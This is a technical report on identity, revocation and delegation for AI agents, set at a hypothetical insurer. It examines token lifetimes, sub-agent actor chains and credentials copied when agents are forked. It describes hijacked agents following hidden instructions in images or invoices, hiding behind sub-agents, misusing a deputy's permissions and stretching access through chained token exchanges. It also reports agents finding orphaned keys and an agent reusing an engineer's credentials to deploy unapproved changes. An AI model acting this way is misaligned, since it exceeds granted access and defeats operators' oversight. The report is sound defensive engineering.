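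In the base draft, McGuinness (2026) describes how an authorization server could revoke a single instance's access. The server looks up the instance by both its attester and its identifier, because different attesters may use the same identifier. It then cancels every active token that names this pair as the actor and refuses to issue new ones until some condition is met, such as the end of a temporary block. Nobody has to find the instance's tokens one by one, and Alice's other sessions continue.

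The draft does not define how anyone triggers the revocation. If the project tracker detects sess-9f2c deleting issues, it can refuse that instance's requests. To stop the instance at other services, the tracker must report it to the platform or the authorization server by a method they have agreed on.

Even then, some services will accept a revoked token. Many access tokens are signed documents that a service can check alone, by verifying the signature with the authorization server's public key and checking the expiry time. This is fast, and it works when the authorization server is down. But revocation changes only the server's records, so the token still passes both checks. If the server revokes sess-9f2c two minutes after issuing its token, a service that checks offline will accept that token for another 28 minutes, until it expires.

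A service can instead ask the authorization server whether a token is still active (introspection). Services usually cache the answer to reduce calls, so a revocation can go unnoticed until the cached answer expires. If each service caches answers for one minute, a busy agent on a 30-minute task would cause about 30 checks at each service it uses. With five-minute tokens, the agent would need only six tokens over the same period, but a revoked one could work for up to five minutes. The choice between expiry and introspection therefore depends partly on how many extra calls are acceptable for faster revocation.

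The issuer can also notify services when it revokes a credential. Kasselman and colleagues point to the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which lets services subscribe to events such as a session being revoked. A subscriber must then stop accepting the affected tokens without undue delay. This avoids constant checking, but the notices don't reach services that haven't subscribed.

Artis's pattern allows revocation of a single token, agent or task, or of a whole chain of agents that have delegated work to each other. Artis gives a propagation time of under 30 seconds, but this is a design figure, and the article reports no measurement to support it. Services could meet it only if they receive revocation notices or check for revocations often enough.

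*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for the stricter approach of authorizing each tool call separately instead of granting broad trust at the start. If each decision used current revocation records, a revoked agent's next call would fail. But the system making the decisions has to be available for every call, so an insurer might use this approach only for payments and let agents read public pages with an ordinary token.

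### Agents that run for days

Short-lived tokens work best when the task ends before the token expires. An agent that handles an injury claim for a week would need 2,016 five-minute tokens for each service it used continuously. That number of requests may be manageable, but each renewal must succeed, and one could fail between two steps that belong together, such as ordering a payment and recording it.

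Automatic renewal also weakens the protection that expiry is supposed to give. If an issuer keeps renewing an agent's five-minute tokens for a week without checking anything, the agent in effect has a week-long permission. Short lifetimes do give the issuer regular opportunities to refuse renewal. Kasselman and colleagues treat each renewal as a moment to check the agent's software, environment and operating state again.

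OAuth clients usually maintain long-term access with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. In McGuinness's scheme, an instance can use a refresh token only with the key it had when the server issued the token. McGuinness warns that a refresh without a new assertion may keep an instance's name in new tokens long after that instance has ended. The authorization server should therefore prefer to ask for a fresh assertion, which the attester can decline to sign once it has shut the instance down. McGuinness also requires the fresh assertion to come from the same attester and carry the same identifier, so that one instance can't take over another's access.

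Artis lets an agent on a long task renew its token a limited number of times. The service logs each renewal, and no renewal can add permissions. With a limit of 12, an agent with five-minute tokens would have to stop after 65 minutes. That is a sensible safeguard for a two-minute task that has got stuck, but the injury claim needs a different limit or a person who renews the permission from time to time.

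At Norwick, the photo readers could use tokens that last a few minutes, with no revocation system. The claims agent, which runs for a week, would be better off with a somewhat longer token, used at services that check back with the issuer or subscribe to its notices. It needs no access token while it waits overnight for a photograph, so the platform can let the old one expire.

### Rotation and abandoned credentials

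Like tokens, keys and other credentials need to be replaced at intervals, so that a stolen copy soon becomes useless. This is called rotation. Kasselman and colleagues note that SPIFFE systems rotate credentials automatically and supply a new key with each new credential. They advise against fixed API keys partly because these usually last a long time and are difficult to rotate.

Replacing an agent's certificate can disable its token before the token expires. This happens when the authorization server has tied the token to a particular certificate, because the token then works only while the agent holds that certificate. If Norwick replaces its certificates every hour and an agent gets a 30-minute token ten minutes before a replacement, the token stops working 20 minutes before it expires. McGuinness advises operators to choose certificate and token lifetimes together.

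Some credentials remain after the agent has gone, such as an API key that a developer pasted into a configuration file for a trial, a refresh token for a cancelled project, or a client registration whose owner has left the company. In their post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent may find these orphaned credentials and use them to gain access that nobody meant to give it. They add that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, logs and notes. An agent that can read files quickly and tries several routes to its goal is more likely to find them than an employee is.

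Short-lived tokens expire on their own, which is a strong argument for them when 24,000 instances end every day. Norwick would still need to maintain its lasting records. If it sold its pet insurance business, somebody would have to delete the three pet deployments' registrations, cancel their refresh tokens and API keys, and remove their attesters from the list. Norwick should still keep the old instance identifiers in its records, since deleting a credential doesn't require deleting the identifier. Artis forbids ever reusing an identifier, which is stricter than McGuinness's rule.

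### Limits on creating identities

McGuinness points out that when an attester creates identities automatically, a thief with a user's platform password can have it vouch for any number of agents under that user's account, each with a key the thief controls. In the draft, McGuinness advises attesters to limit how quickly each account can create instances and to audit every creation as carefully as they would audit issuing a token.

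Such a limit can also stop an honest mistake from repeating indefinitely. When a service blocks a hijacked photo reader, the reader's parent may keep starting replacements that open the same image. If Norwick allowed no more than ten instances in a session that normally has six, the loop would end after four replacements. A company-wide limit can't be too tight, though, because a hailstorm might bring in a day's motor claims within an hour.

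The authorization server also needs limits, because it detects repeated assertions by storing each serial number until the assertion expires. With Artis's 100,000 tasks a day and assertions that last 300 seconds, it would store about 350 numbers at a time, a trivial load. An attacker who stole an attester key and sent 10,000 new assertions a second would make it store three million. McGuinness recommends a rate limit for each attester and a cap on this storage, and treats a long run of new serial numbers from one attester as a sign of theft. Companies that share an attester also share its rate limit, so a surge at one could slow down the others.

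### When the issuer fails

Frequent renewal makes every agent depend on the issuer. Suppose the authorization server goes down for ten minutes, and Norwick's long-running agents renew at evenly spread times, each when its token expires. About a third of them lose access before the server returns if tokens last 30 minutes, and all of them do if tokens last five. If agents instead renewed halfway through a token's lifetime, those with 30-minute tokens would all keep access, but those with five-minute tokens would still lose it. Renewing early would also double the number of requests. New instances can't get tokens during the outage in any of these cases.

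Short-lived credentials that are issued automatically prevent the downtime that occurs when an administrator forgets to renew a certificate. However, if the issuer has an outage, these credentials can expire before they can be replaced, which also causes downtime. Kasselman and colleagues write that such credentials remove the risk of downtime from expiry, but this is true only of forgotten renewals.

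Theft of the issuer's keys is more serious. In Alice's example, the company has its own key in addition to the attester's, so a thief needs both to get a token. McGuinness also describes an option in which the assertion doubles as the company's login. A thief then needs only the attester's key, at least for agents that act without a user. Short token lifetimes offer little protection against this, because the thief can keep signing new assertions.

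The company can remove the attester from its registration, but the change takes time to take effect everywhere. McGuinness gives the worst-case delay as roughly the sum of the interval between the server's refreshes of the registration, the time it stores the attester's public keys, and the lifetimes of the assertion and the token. In Alice's example, if the server refreshed both the registration and the keys hourly, the delay would be 60 + 60 + 5 + 30 minutes, or just over two and a half hours. Shortening the token's lifetime to five minutes would cut only 25 minutes from that. An operator who wants a faster response has to refresh the registration more often or cancel the tokens directly.

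### Measured speed and cost

The proposals contain few measurements of whether issuers can issue credentials fast enough. McGuinness's profile and Artis's article report no issuance rate or delay from a running system.

*AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival identity protocol, claims that certificates like SPIFFE's take too long to issue for short-lived agents, but gives no figure. It also lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix as companies that use SPIFFE in production. Their use of it suggests that automatic issuance works for large numbers of server programs, though it doesn't show how long a new agent would wait for a certificate.

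*AgentDID* (2026) tests a prototype that registers agents' identifiers on a blockchain, so that no single issuer controls them. In a test of 100 registrations made one after another, each cost an estimated less than a dollar, and the credentials averaged 1.23 kilobytes. In a separate test, pairs of agents authenticated each other, and the number of completed runs rose in proportion to the number of pairs working at once.

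The registrations ran one at a time, so they don't show what would happen if hundreds of agents started together. Cost could also be a problem. Even at ten cents per registration, Norwick would pay $2,400 a day to register every instance, most of which would be gone within minutes.

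## Does a sub-agent get its own identity or act under its parent's?

In each Norwick session, the main agent starts five others, so 20,000 of the 24,000 daily instances are sub-agents. On the car-door claim, one sub-agent has to fetch photographs from the garage that inspected the car, and the garage's system has to identify whose request it is. The sub-agent can use its parent's credential, use its own credential that also names the parent, or have an independent identity with no recorded connection to the parent.

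### Shared, linked and independent identities

| Arrangement | What a service sees | What it can block separately | What happens when the parent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | One agent, whichever of the six sent the request | Nothing smaller than the whole group | Sub-agents can continue until the credential expires, and cancelling it stops them all |
| Linked credential | The sub-agent, its parent and the user | The sub-agent alone | The sub-agent's token works until it expires, unless the issuer cancels descendants' tokens too |
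| Independent identity | The sub-agent only | The sub-agent alone | Nothing changes for the sub-agent |

Sharing a credential is the simplest arrangement, because the sub-agent can start work without requesting a token. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from an industry group whose contributors work at Google, Amazon, IBM and other companies, includes a version of this called a "crew", in which agents that work together use one service account with a label for the group. This fits poorly with the rest of the guide, which recommends a separate identity for each running instance and tells organisations to eliminate shared accounts in the first phase of adoption. In one of its examples of the danger, an agent reuses an engineer's credentials to change production settings and deploy unapproved changes, and it is unclear from the logs who did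 it.

Independent identities suit specialised agents that many other agents call. Microsoft recommends separate blueprints when a coordinating agent's helpers belong to different teams or run on different platforms, so that an attacker who steals one group's keys can't use another group's identities. In McGuinness's base draft, an agent that acts on its own authority appears as the token's subject, in place of a user.

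An independent sub-agent may have permissions its parent lacks, which a hijacked parent could exploit. Norwick's fraud checker, for instance, might be able to read every customer's claims. A hijacked main agent could ask it about other customers, and the claims database would receive what looked like an ordinary request from the fraud checker. Security engineers call a program misled in this way a confused deputy. To prevent this, the Coalition for Secure AI calls for permission checks at every step between agents and again at the final service. It also separates an agent's own permissions from those it uses on someone else's behalf.

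A sub-agent with a linked credential acts under its own name but gets its permissions from its parent. Microsoft's temporary identities look similar, but their permissions come from the blueprint and aren't automatically limited to the coordinating agent's current task.

### Exchanging the parent's token for a narrower one

The usual proposal for linked credentials is token exchange, a 2020 OAuth extension that lets a program trade one token for another. McGuinness continues the example of Alice's project tracker to show how this would work. Alice's assistant, instance sess-9f2c, delegates the job of summarizing a long discussion about one issue.

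1. The platform starts a sub-agent, sess-a114, which runs a smaller model. It gives the sub-agent its own key and signed assertion, as it did for the parent.
2. The sub-agent sends the authorization server the parent's access token, which shows whose permission it wants to use, and its own assertion, which shows who will be acting.
3. The server checks both and decides, under its own policy, whether to allow the exchange.
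4. The server issues a new token that works only with sess-a114's key. The parent could read projects and edit issues, but the sub-agent can only read projects.

The new token contains a nested record, the actor chain. With most fields removed and the identifiers shortened, it looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "scope": "projects.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sess-a114",
    "act": {
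      "sub": "sess-9f2c"
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the subject, Alice, and each "act" introduces an actor. The outer actor makes the request, so sess-a114 is acting for sess-9f2c, which is acting for Alice. The tracker can log all three names and block sess-a114 while the parent keeps working. The sub-agent has handled the parent's token but can't use it at the tracker without the parent's key.

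The sub-agent in this example needs to read only one discussion, but its narrowed token still lets it read projects in general. McGuinness leaves finer permissions to a separate OAuth extension for describing specific operations. Norwick would need something similar to limit a photo reader to one claim's photographs rather than everything the garage holds for Norwick.

### Why starting sub-agents can't hide the parent

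A hijacked agent might start a sub-agent so that its harmful requests arrive under a new name. McGuinness's scheme prevents this, because the server copies the parent's entry into the sub-agent's token. If the sub-agent starts another agent, that agent's token lists both the parent and the sub-agent. The server may add an agent to this list only if that agent has presented its own evidence, so a hijacked agent can't add the name of an uninvolved agent.

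This protection covers only tokens that agents get by exchange. If the platform's policy also let a sub-agent request a token on its own authority, that token would not name the parent, so the server has to refuse such requests from agents that should be acting for another. A sub-agent that has no token and asks its parent to make every call doesn't appear in the chain.

The guarantee also holds only within systems that follow the scheme. Norwick's main agent might ask an outside valuation firm's agent to price the repair, and that agent might get its tokens from the firm's own authorization server. McGuinness defines no additional rules for this case and leaves it to the organisations' policies. South argues that the service at the end of a chain must be able to cryptographically verify the whole path back to the user, and that this becomes harder when the path crosses organisations.

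An ordinary actor chain doesn't provide that proof. The IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) points out that the authorization server alone assembles the chain, so a service that reads it has to trust the server about every earlier step. If the valuation firm's server left out Norwick's main agent or named the wrong one, the garage couldn't detect the error from the token.

Several drafts from spring 2026 try to fix this. The IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for each step that records which server added the actor and which key the actor used. The receipts link together, so a service can check the earlier steps without relying only on the latest server. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) defines six ways to preserve a chain, some of which disclose all of it and others only part. Norwick might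 want partial disclosure if it didn't want every garage to see how its agents divide up a claim. But a service that sees only part of the chain can't tell from the token who started the agent it is dealing with.

### Linking agents outside the token

Chan and colleagues suggest that each instance's ID include or point to the IDs of its ancestors (the instances that led to it) and its descendants (the instances that came from it). A token can list only ancestors, because the server issues it before the agent has started any sub-agents. With descendant links, an investigator who found that the main agent on the car-door claim was faulty could also find the five agents it started.

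In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to run a personalised influence campaign, and the agent creates many descendants, each targeting one person. An investigator looking at a single descendant would see only one suspicious conversation, but could follow the ancestor link to the agent behind the whole campaign.

In the scam-call case, an agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies, and each one makes fraudulent calls through a telephone service. The service stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records. When victims complain, the police can trace the separate calls through linked IDs to the original agent and its user. This works only if every company involved issues linked IDs. A scammer could choose a company that doesn't, or run the agents privately. Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone service could respond by requiring an ID before it connects a call.

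Some agents have more than one parent. Chan and colleagues describe software that sets two users' instances to debate each other and gives both users the result. They recommend a new ID for the combined system, with links to both original instances, because the originals can keep running separately. The links help users decide whether to trust the result, since a weakness in either instance, such as being easy to manipulate, could affect it.

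An actor chain doesn't represent combined agents well, because each level of the record has room for only one earlier actor and the token has only one subject. If Norwick combined a home claims agent and a travel claims agent to investigate two policyholders' claims for the same laptop, an ordinary chain could include only one of the agents and one of the policyholders. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent that several people share. A separate record of links is therefore better for investigating combined agents, although a service can't tell from it whose permissions apply.

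Links also fail when the company running the agents doesn't see the connection. If a user's own software combines the answers of two hosted instances, or the user pastes an old conversation into a new chat, the host sees two ordinary sessions. Companies could look for similar inputs across one user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high. Agents can also break the link. If the main agent writes instructions to a shared file and an unrelated agent later follows them, neither agent's ID shows that one directed the other.

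### Separate names in a shared process

Giving sub-agents separate identities does not necessarily isolate them. In Microsoft's retailer example, the three agents have separate identities but run in the same Kubernetes namespace (a division of a server cluster) and share one trust boundary. An attacker who takes over the stock agent may therefore also gain control of the other two.

Agents that run inside a single process are even less isolated, because code in that process can usually read all of its memory, including the other agents' keys and tokens. McGuinness warns that a process that extracts an agent's key and current evidence can act as that agent until they expire. If a photo reader took the main agent's key, its requests would appear under the main agent's name. The log would then identify the wrong agent, whereas with a shared credential it would only have left unclear which agent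 made the request.

Whether this happens depends on the kind of attack. Hidden instructions in an image can change what the photo reader's model does, but they don't by themselves let it read the process's memory. If the software around the models holds the keys and attaches the right token to each agent's calls, separate identities limit the damage even though the agents share a process. The photo reader can use only its own narrow permissions, so it can't request other people's vehicle records, which it could do with its parent's credential.

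Agents that can run arbitrary code, however, need separate processes or virtual machines, and separate accounts on the machine, before anyone can rely on their separate names. Hidden instructions could make a coding agent on a developer's laptop, for example, run a command that searches for other agents' keys. For agents on users' machines, McGuinness recommends keeping keys in a hardware-backed store where one is available. This makes a key difficult to copy, but malicious code may still be able to request a signature from the store.

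Attribution also helps with ordinary faults. If a photo reader gets stuck in a loop, its name in the log will be correct because it isn't impersonating anyone, so a service can slow down the right agent.

A sub-agent can also cause harm through the results it returns, without using anyone's credential. The photo reader might report that the garage needs the records of six other vehicles, and the main agent, which has the necessary permission, might request them. The log would correctly name the main agent as the requester. To trace the request back to the photo reader, an investigator would need a record of the messages between the two agents. The Coalition for Secure AI lists a related threat, in which agents pass data or calls to each other and together do something none of them could do alone.

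For Norwick, separate identities inside one process seem worthwhile for agents that only read documents and call approved tools, because they add little overhead and let each agent have narrower permissions. But these identities would be poor evidence in a dispute about an agent that could run its own code.

### Deep and wide trees

A sub-agent can start its own sub-agents, forming a tree. Each token contains only the path from its agent back to the user, so it gets longer with each level of the tree but not with more agents at the same level. In McGuinness's example, the entry for an earlier actor adds about 160 characters, or about 210 once encoded. Many web servers reject a header longer than about eight kilobytes by default, and a chain like this would reach that limit only after more than thirty levels. Adding signed receipts or details about each model would make it reach the limit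 sooner.

Delay also grows with depth, because each agent needs a token before it can exchange it for another. Suppose every exchange takes a tenth of a second, and every agent starts five others until there are four levels below the main agent, for a total of 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 sub-agents. An agent at the bottom waits 0.4 seconds for four exchanges in a row, but the authorization server has to handle 780 requests. At Norwick, where there is only one level, the exchanges would add 20,000 requests a day. That averages about one every four seconds, a rate almost any server could handle.

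South describes a faster alternative. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder add restrictions and pass the result on without contacting the issuer. The main agent could give each sub-agent a narrower token immediately, even if the server was down. But the issuer has no record of these tokens, so they are harder to revoke. A photo reader that runs for twenty seconds can easily wait a tenth of a second for the server to check its evidence and record its name. The faster formats make more sense for deep trees of sub-agents or for agents that often lose their connection.

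Organisations also need to limit how far a tree of sub-agents can grow. McGuinness defines no separate permission for starting sub-agents, so who may exchange a token depends on the authorization server's ordinary policy. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a maximum depth, which organisations can enforce by restricting exchanges, keeping token lifetimes short and limiting which services accept a token. When outside agents are involved, an organisation should at least limit the permissions it grants and how long they last.

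Short token lifetimes limit how long a tree of agents keeps its access only if each sub-agent's token expires no later than its parent's. If the server instead granted a new 30 minutes at every exchange, each agent could start a successor one minute before its own token expired, and ten such exchanges would extend the original 30 minutes to 320.

Even with a maximum depth, one agent could still start a thousand others directly. South suggests giving an agent a fixed number of operations, so that the damage stays limited even if revocation is late. The agents in a tree have to share that number. Otherwise, a main agent and its five sub-agents, with 100 requests each, could make 600 in a session. Norwick could split the original 100 among the six agents, but a photo reader might then run out while another agent had requests left. A shared counter would avoid this, but each request would need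 an extra check.

### Revoking a parent and its descendants

When Norwick revokes a hijacked main agent, its sub-agents may still be following its instructions. McGuinness's profile does not specify what happens to an instance's descendants when the authorization server revokes it. If the server cancels only the tokens in which sess-9f2c is the current actor, sess-a114 can keep reading Alice's projects until its own token expires.

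The Coalition for Secure AI recommends cancelling everything downstream, either through a central revocation service or by notifying the systems involved. The actor chain makes this easier, because every descendant's token contains the parent's identifier. A server that keeps a searchable record of the chains it has issued could find the whole tree with one query. However, some services check tokens offline and still wouldn't learn about revocations.

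A service could also try to block the whole tree itself by refusing any token that mentions sess-9f2c. The token-exchange standard doesn't support this because, as Prasad and colleagues point out, it treats earlier actors as informational only, so a service isn't supposed to base access decisions on them. The tracker would have to adopt a stricter rule of its own or wait for the authorization server to act.

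Access is hardest to revoke when agents have narrowed tokens without contacting the issuer. South calls this problem largely unsolved, because if a user revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear way to also revoke the chain of tokens that other agents may already have passed on. Services could check with the issuer before accepting such tokens, but they would lose much of the speed that made the tokens attractive.

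Whether sub-agents should stop when their parent ends depends on why it ended. If an attacker hijacked the main agent, its sub-agents should stop too, because the main agent wrote their instructions. They should also stop if the policyholder withdraws consent, because all their permissions came from that consent. But if the main agent crashed, Norwick may want the photo reader to finish so that a replacement can use its results. The photo reader's token would still correctly name the old main agent as its parent, but it wouldn't show which agent is now using the results.

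Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause damage. If a sub-agent has ordered a payment but not yet recorded it, its replacement could order the payment again. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore allows a grace period for operations under way, but favours fast revocation where the risk is high. Norwick could let a sub-agent record a completed payment during that period but not order another.

If the photo reader is hijacked instead, revoking it and its descendants leaves the main agent running. The main agent may already have read a report containing the attacker's instructions and passed parts of it to the other four sub-agents. Before letting the session continue, Norwick would need to check what the photo reader had returned and which agents had read it.

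## What happens to credentials when an agent is copied?

When an engineer forks the main agent on the car-door claim so that a claims manager can compare two settlement offers, both copies inherit the original's private key and unexpired tokens. Unless the platform replaces these credentials, outside services will treat the copies as one agent.

### Why platforms fork agents

One reason for copying is to avoid repeating the set-up. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works on AWS Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand in microVMs (small virtual machines that start quickly). Downloading and initialising a program can take up to 60 seconds. If the platform does this once and saves a snapshot, it can start every later copy by restoring the snapshot, which can take as little as four milliseconds.

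Forking also lets an agent try several approaches at once. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, tested this with agents that operate chip-design software, which can hold tens of gigabytes in memory. Copying a session through files on disk took 86.5 seconds, and their system cut this to 1.03 seconds. All the copies read the same memory pages, and a copy gets its own version of a page only when it changes that page. A copy therefore reads the same stored private key as the original until it overwrites that key.

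*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) forks a whole desktop, so an agent can try several sequences of clicks from the same browser page and keep the one that works. Forking is also available commercially through Google Cloud, where customers can start several sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run code, from one snapshot to explore different paths (*Manage snapshots*).

### What a snapshot contains

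A full snapshot captures nearly everything an agent could use to prove who it is. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, a snapshot in the newer Lambda MicroVMs service includes the memory of every running process, the disk, and any open files and network connections. The memory may hold keys, tokens and the internal state of random number generators. Huang and colleagues point out that a snapshot of a personal desktop commonly also includes browser cookies and remote-login keys.

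Some checkpoints save an agent's disk but not its live memory. Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, describes one such design in *From fork() to Fleet* (2026), and *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) reports that current coding agents such as Claude Code also mostly save files. A disk-only checkpoint copies a key that a developer has pasted into a configuration file, but not one that exists only in memory.

Snapshots also copy secrets from memory into storage. If Norwick takes a full snapshot on Monday and keeps it until Friday, anyone who can read the file on Friday can extract the private key. The access tokens will have expired by then, but the key and any refresh token may still work. Norwick should restrict access to its snapshots as tightly as to its keys, and delete them once it no longer needs them for the claim.

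### How a copied key defeats the check

A fork copies a token together with the proof-of-possession key that is meant to protect it:

1. Before the fork, the main agent holds a private key and a token that contains a fingerprint of the matching public key.
2. The platform takes a snapshot and starts copies A and B from it, each with the key and the token.
3. Copy A requests the car's service history and signs a fresh proof. The vehicle-records service checks the signature, the time and the fingerprint, and accepts the request.
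4. Copy B sends a different request with its own fresh proof. This passes the same checks.
5. Copy B then opens an invoice containing hostile instructions and starts requesting other people's records. The service blocks the identifier or the key, which also stops copy A.

The cryptography still works correctly when an agent and its key are copied, so both copies can produce valid proofs. Each proof shows that the sender has the key, but it doesn't rule out that another copy has it too. Asking the authorization server whether the token is still active doesn't help, because the answer is the same for both copies. A hardware-backed key store doesn't help either if both copies run on one machine and can request signatures from it.

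### Duplicated random numbers and request IDs

Brooker and colleagues set out the wider problem for ordinary server programs before platforms began forking agents in this way. Many programs use a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence of numbers. If a platform copies the generator's state, both copies continue with the same sequence. This can cause several kinds of failure:

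- **Repeated request IDs.** Services often treat two calls with the same ID as one, so that a retry doesn't place an order twice. If copy A orders a valuation of the door and copy B orders one of the bumper under the same ID, the valuer may carry out only one.
- **Broken encryption.** Some common encryption methods need a number that the program has never used before with the same key. Reusing one undermines the protection.
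- **Synchronised retries.** Programs wait a random time before retrying a failed request, so that they don't all return at once. Copies may choose the same wait and overload a service that is just recovering.

This problem can occur even when the cloud provider and the customer both follow good practice. The provider may refresh the operating system's randomness after a restore, and the customer may use a secure generator, but the generator inside the program gets no signal that it needs a new seed.

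Brooker and colleagues compare three ways for a program to detect that its virtual machine may have been copied. The first is wiping on suspension, in which a program marks sensitive parts of its memory and Linux clears them when the machine is suspended for a snapshot. A random number generator that finds zeros in place of its state then gets a new seed. The second is Microsoft's VM Generation ID, which dates from Windows Server 2012 and is a random number that changes when someone clones the machine. The third is the Linux System Generation ID, a counter that goes up when the machine is cloned. Programs can watch the counter and confirm that they have responded to the change.

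| | Wiping on suspension | Microsoft's generation ID | Linux generation ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps marked secrets out of the snapshot | Yes | No | No |
| Also works when a single process forks | Yes | No | No |
| Supplies new randomness itself | No | Yes | No |
| Lets the platform wait until programs have reacted | No | No | Yes |
| Works without administrator rights | Yes | No | Yes |

Wiping is the most direct remedy for a copied key, because the key never reaches the snapshot. A generation number only lets a program detect that something has changed, and a program that doesn't check it will keep using the old key. Wiping also removes the key from the original, which has to get a new one if it continues after the snapshot. A system that forks agents without suspending a virtual machine, as TimeTravelContainer does, would need its own trigger for the wipe.

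None of the three fully protects a value that is created before the copy but used after it. If copy A and copy B both inherit a request ID that the original had generated but not yet sent, they will both send the same ID even if each then gets a new seed. Brooker and colleagues therefore call for a barrier outside the program that holds back connections and other effects until the renewal is complete. In their tests, getting a new seed from the operating system took only about 11 microseconds, and checking for a change had no measurable effect on the speed of a standard generator.

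### What cloud providers have adopted

Microsoft's generation ID has been in use the longest. The Windows cryptography software relies on it, and other virtual machine software, including VMware's, supports it. But it provides no protection if a copy keeps the same ID. Flexera's *Prevent FlexNet inventory agent AgentID collisions when cloning virtual machines* warns that clones of a master image often share a generation ID along with other hardware identifiers. Flexera's inventory software may then record several machines as one.

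Linux support is less clear. Brooker and colleagues describe both Linux interfaces as contributions to the kernel, but in their conclusion they list only the generation ID as part of the kernel's main version.

AWS's 2026 documentation for Lambda MicroVMs warns that if code generates unique IDs, secrets or random seeds while building an image, every microVM started from that image will share them. AWS advises developers to generate these values after the microVM starts, and to reset any that already exist, which they can do with a hook that runs code at start-up. It also recommends random number generators that draw on the operating system's randomness, and supplies a patched version of the encryption library OpenSSL.

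That advice works for an image built before the agent starts work. The main agent on the car-door claim followed it by getting its key and token after starting, but a fork in the middle of the claim still copies both. A platform that forks working agents therefore has to repeat the reset at every fork.

### Keeping secrets outside the copied environment

A platform can avoid copying a secret by storing it outside the environment that a snapshot captures. At Norwick, a proxy (a program that relays requests) would run outside the agent's environment. The agent would send it a request without credentials, and the proxy would add the token, sign the proof and pass the request on. A snapshot of the agent would then contain neither the token nor the key.

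*DeltaBox* (2026) has a similar structure. A separate proxy process owns all connections to the AI model, and checkpoints exclude it. This design is meant to prevent broken connections after a fork, not to protect keys. When DeltaBox restores an agent, the agent inherits the original's channel to the proxy and resumes without reconnecting. If Norwick's two copies shared a channel like this, the proxy would sign requests from both with the same key. Each copy needs its own channel so that the proxy can choose the right credential.

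The software around an agent can also hide secrets from the commands the agent runs. One option in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) is to run every command without the agent's own credential or any environment variable whose name suggests a secret. A tool that needs a token then needs explicit approval to get it. Secret files inside a project are harder to handle, because hiding them can break ordinary work and leaving them readable exposes them to a hijacked agent.

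Huang and colleagues close every external connection at the moment of the fork, because a remote server can't safely treat two branches as the same endpoint. Each branch then has to reconnect, which stops the copies from mixing their data on one connection. But a browser that reconnects with a copied cookie is still logged in as the same user.

The simplest case is a copy that needs no outside access. If copies A and B only have to draft settlement offers from documents already in their memory, Norwick can disconnect both from the network and give neither a credential. If they need an outside service, isolating them on Norwick's own machines isn't enough, because both copies would be changing the same remote records. As *Planarian* (2026) points out, the service itself has to support separate branches.

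### Enrolling each copy afresh

When copies do need outside access, each can go through the same process as a new instance. McGuinness's draft makes this necessary for at least one of them. Under McGuinness's rules, an identifier must be unique among all the instances an attester vouches for, whichever company runs them, so two running copies can't share one. At Norwick, a safe order would be:

1. The platform creates the copies with their network access switched off.
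2. It deletes the old key and tokens from each copy and resets the random number generators.
3. It gives each copy a new key. The attester assigns each a new identifier and records which instance it came from.
4. The platform lets the copies contact the authorization server, which issues new tokens and cancels those tied to the old key.
5. The platform restores the rest of the network access.

The platform has to delete the old key itself, because a hijacked agent might keep its key when asked to delete it. Cancelling the old tokens gives some protection if the platform misses a copy of the key, though services that check tokens offline will still accept them until they expire. The attester must also stop vouching for the old key, or anyone who has that key could obtain new tokens.

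If enrolling a copy and getting its token takes a tenth of a second, that adds little to a one-second fork but is 25 times as long as a four-millisecond restore. A platform that creates hundreds of short-lived branches could wait to enrol each branch until it first needs an outside service, since many will end before then.

Okta's *Cloned server detection* describes how its access software recognises a cloud server cloned from an enrolled one and creates a separate inventory entry for it. Enrolling a copied AI agent is harder because the agent may hold tokens from many services, each with its own issuer.

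### Giving each copy narrower permissions

A copy's new credentials can grant less access than the original had. Huang and colleagues give each branch its own security profile, based on what an application needed when a person used it. Their test computer exposed more than 100,000 files and 400 system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). Typical tasks used about a quarter of those calls and a tiny fraction of the files, so a branch can often do its job without access to remote-login keys or cloud credentials. But the profiles are incomplete, because agents also run scripts that the person never used.

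Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, goes further and rechecks every permission when an agent is forked. Agent libOS is a runtime, software that runs agents and controls their access to files, tools and outside services. It keeps the credentials for outside services in the host program, so a model can choose a registered service but can't supply a credential or address of its own. When it forks an agent from a checkpoint, it does the following:

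1. It assigns new process identities to the agent and any sub-agents saved with it.
2. It discards actions that the model had requested but the runtime had not yet carried out.
3. It compares the saved permissions with those the source agent has now, and removes any that are revoked, expired or limited to a certain number of uses.
4. It applies the current limits on the task, so the copy's permissions can be narrower than the source's but not wider.
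5. It reserves the copy's budget from its current parent's, so that forking doesn't create a second budget.

Suppose Norwick saved a checkpoint of the main agent at 9:00 and forked it at 11:00. The copy would keep only one of these four permissions:

| Permission at 9:00 | Position at 11:00 | Does the copy get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the car's service history | Still valid | Yes |
| Read the garage's photographs | Norwick revoked it at 10:00 | No |
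| Read the policyholder's file until 10:30 | Expired | No |
| Order one payment | Valid and unused | No |

The last rule applies even though the agent hasn't ordered the payment, because if the copy kept the permission, the source and the copy could each order a payment. Making the copy ask for a new approval gives the claims manager a chance to notice that two agents want to pay.

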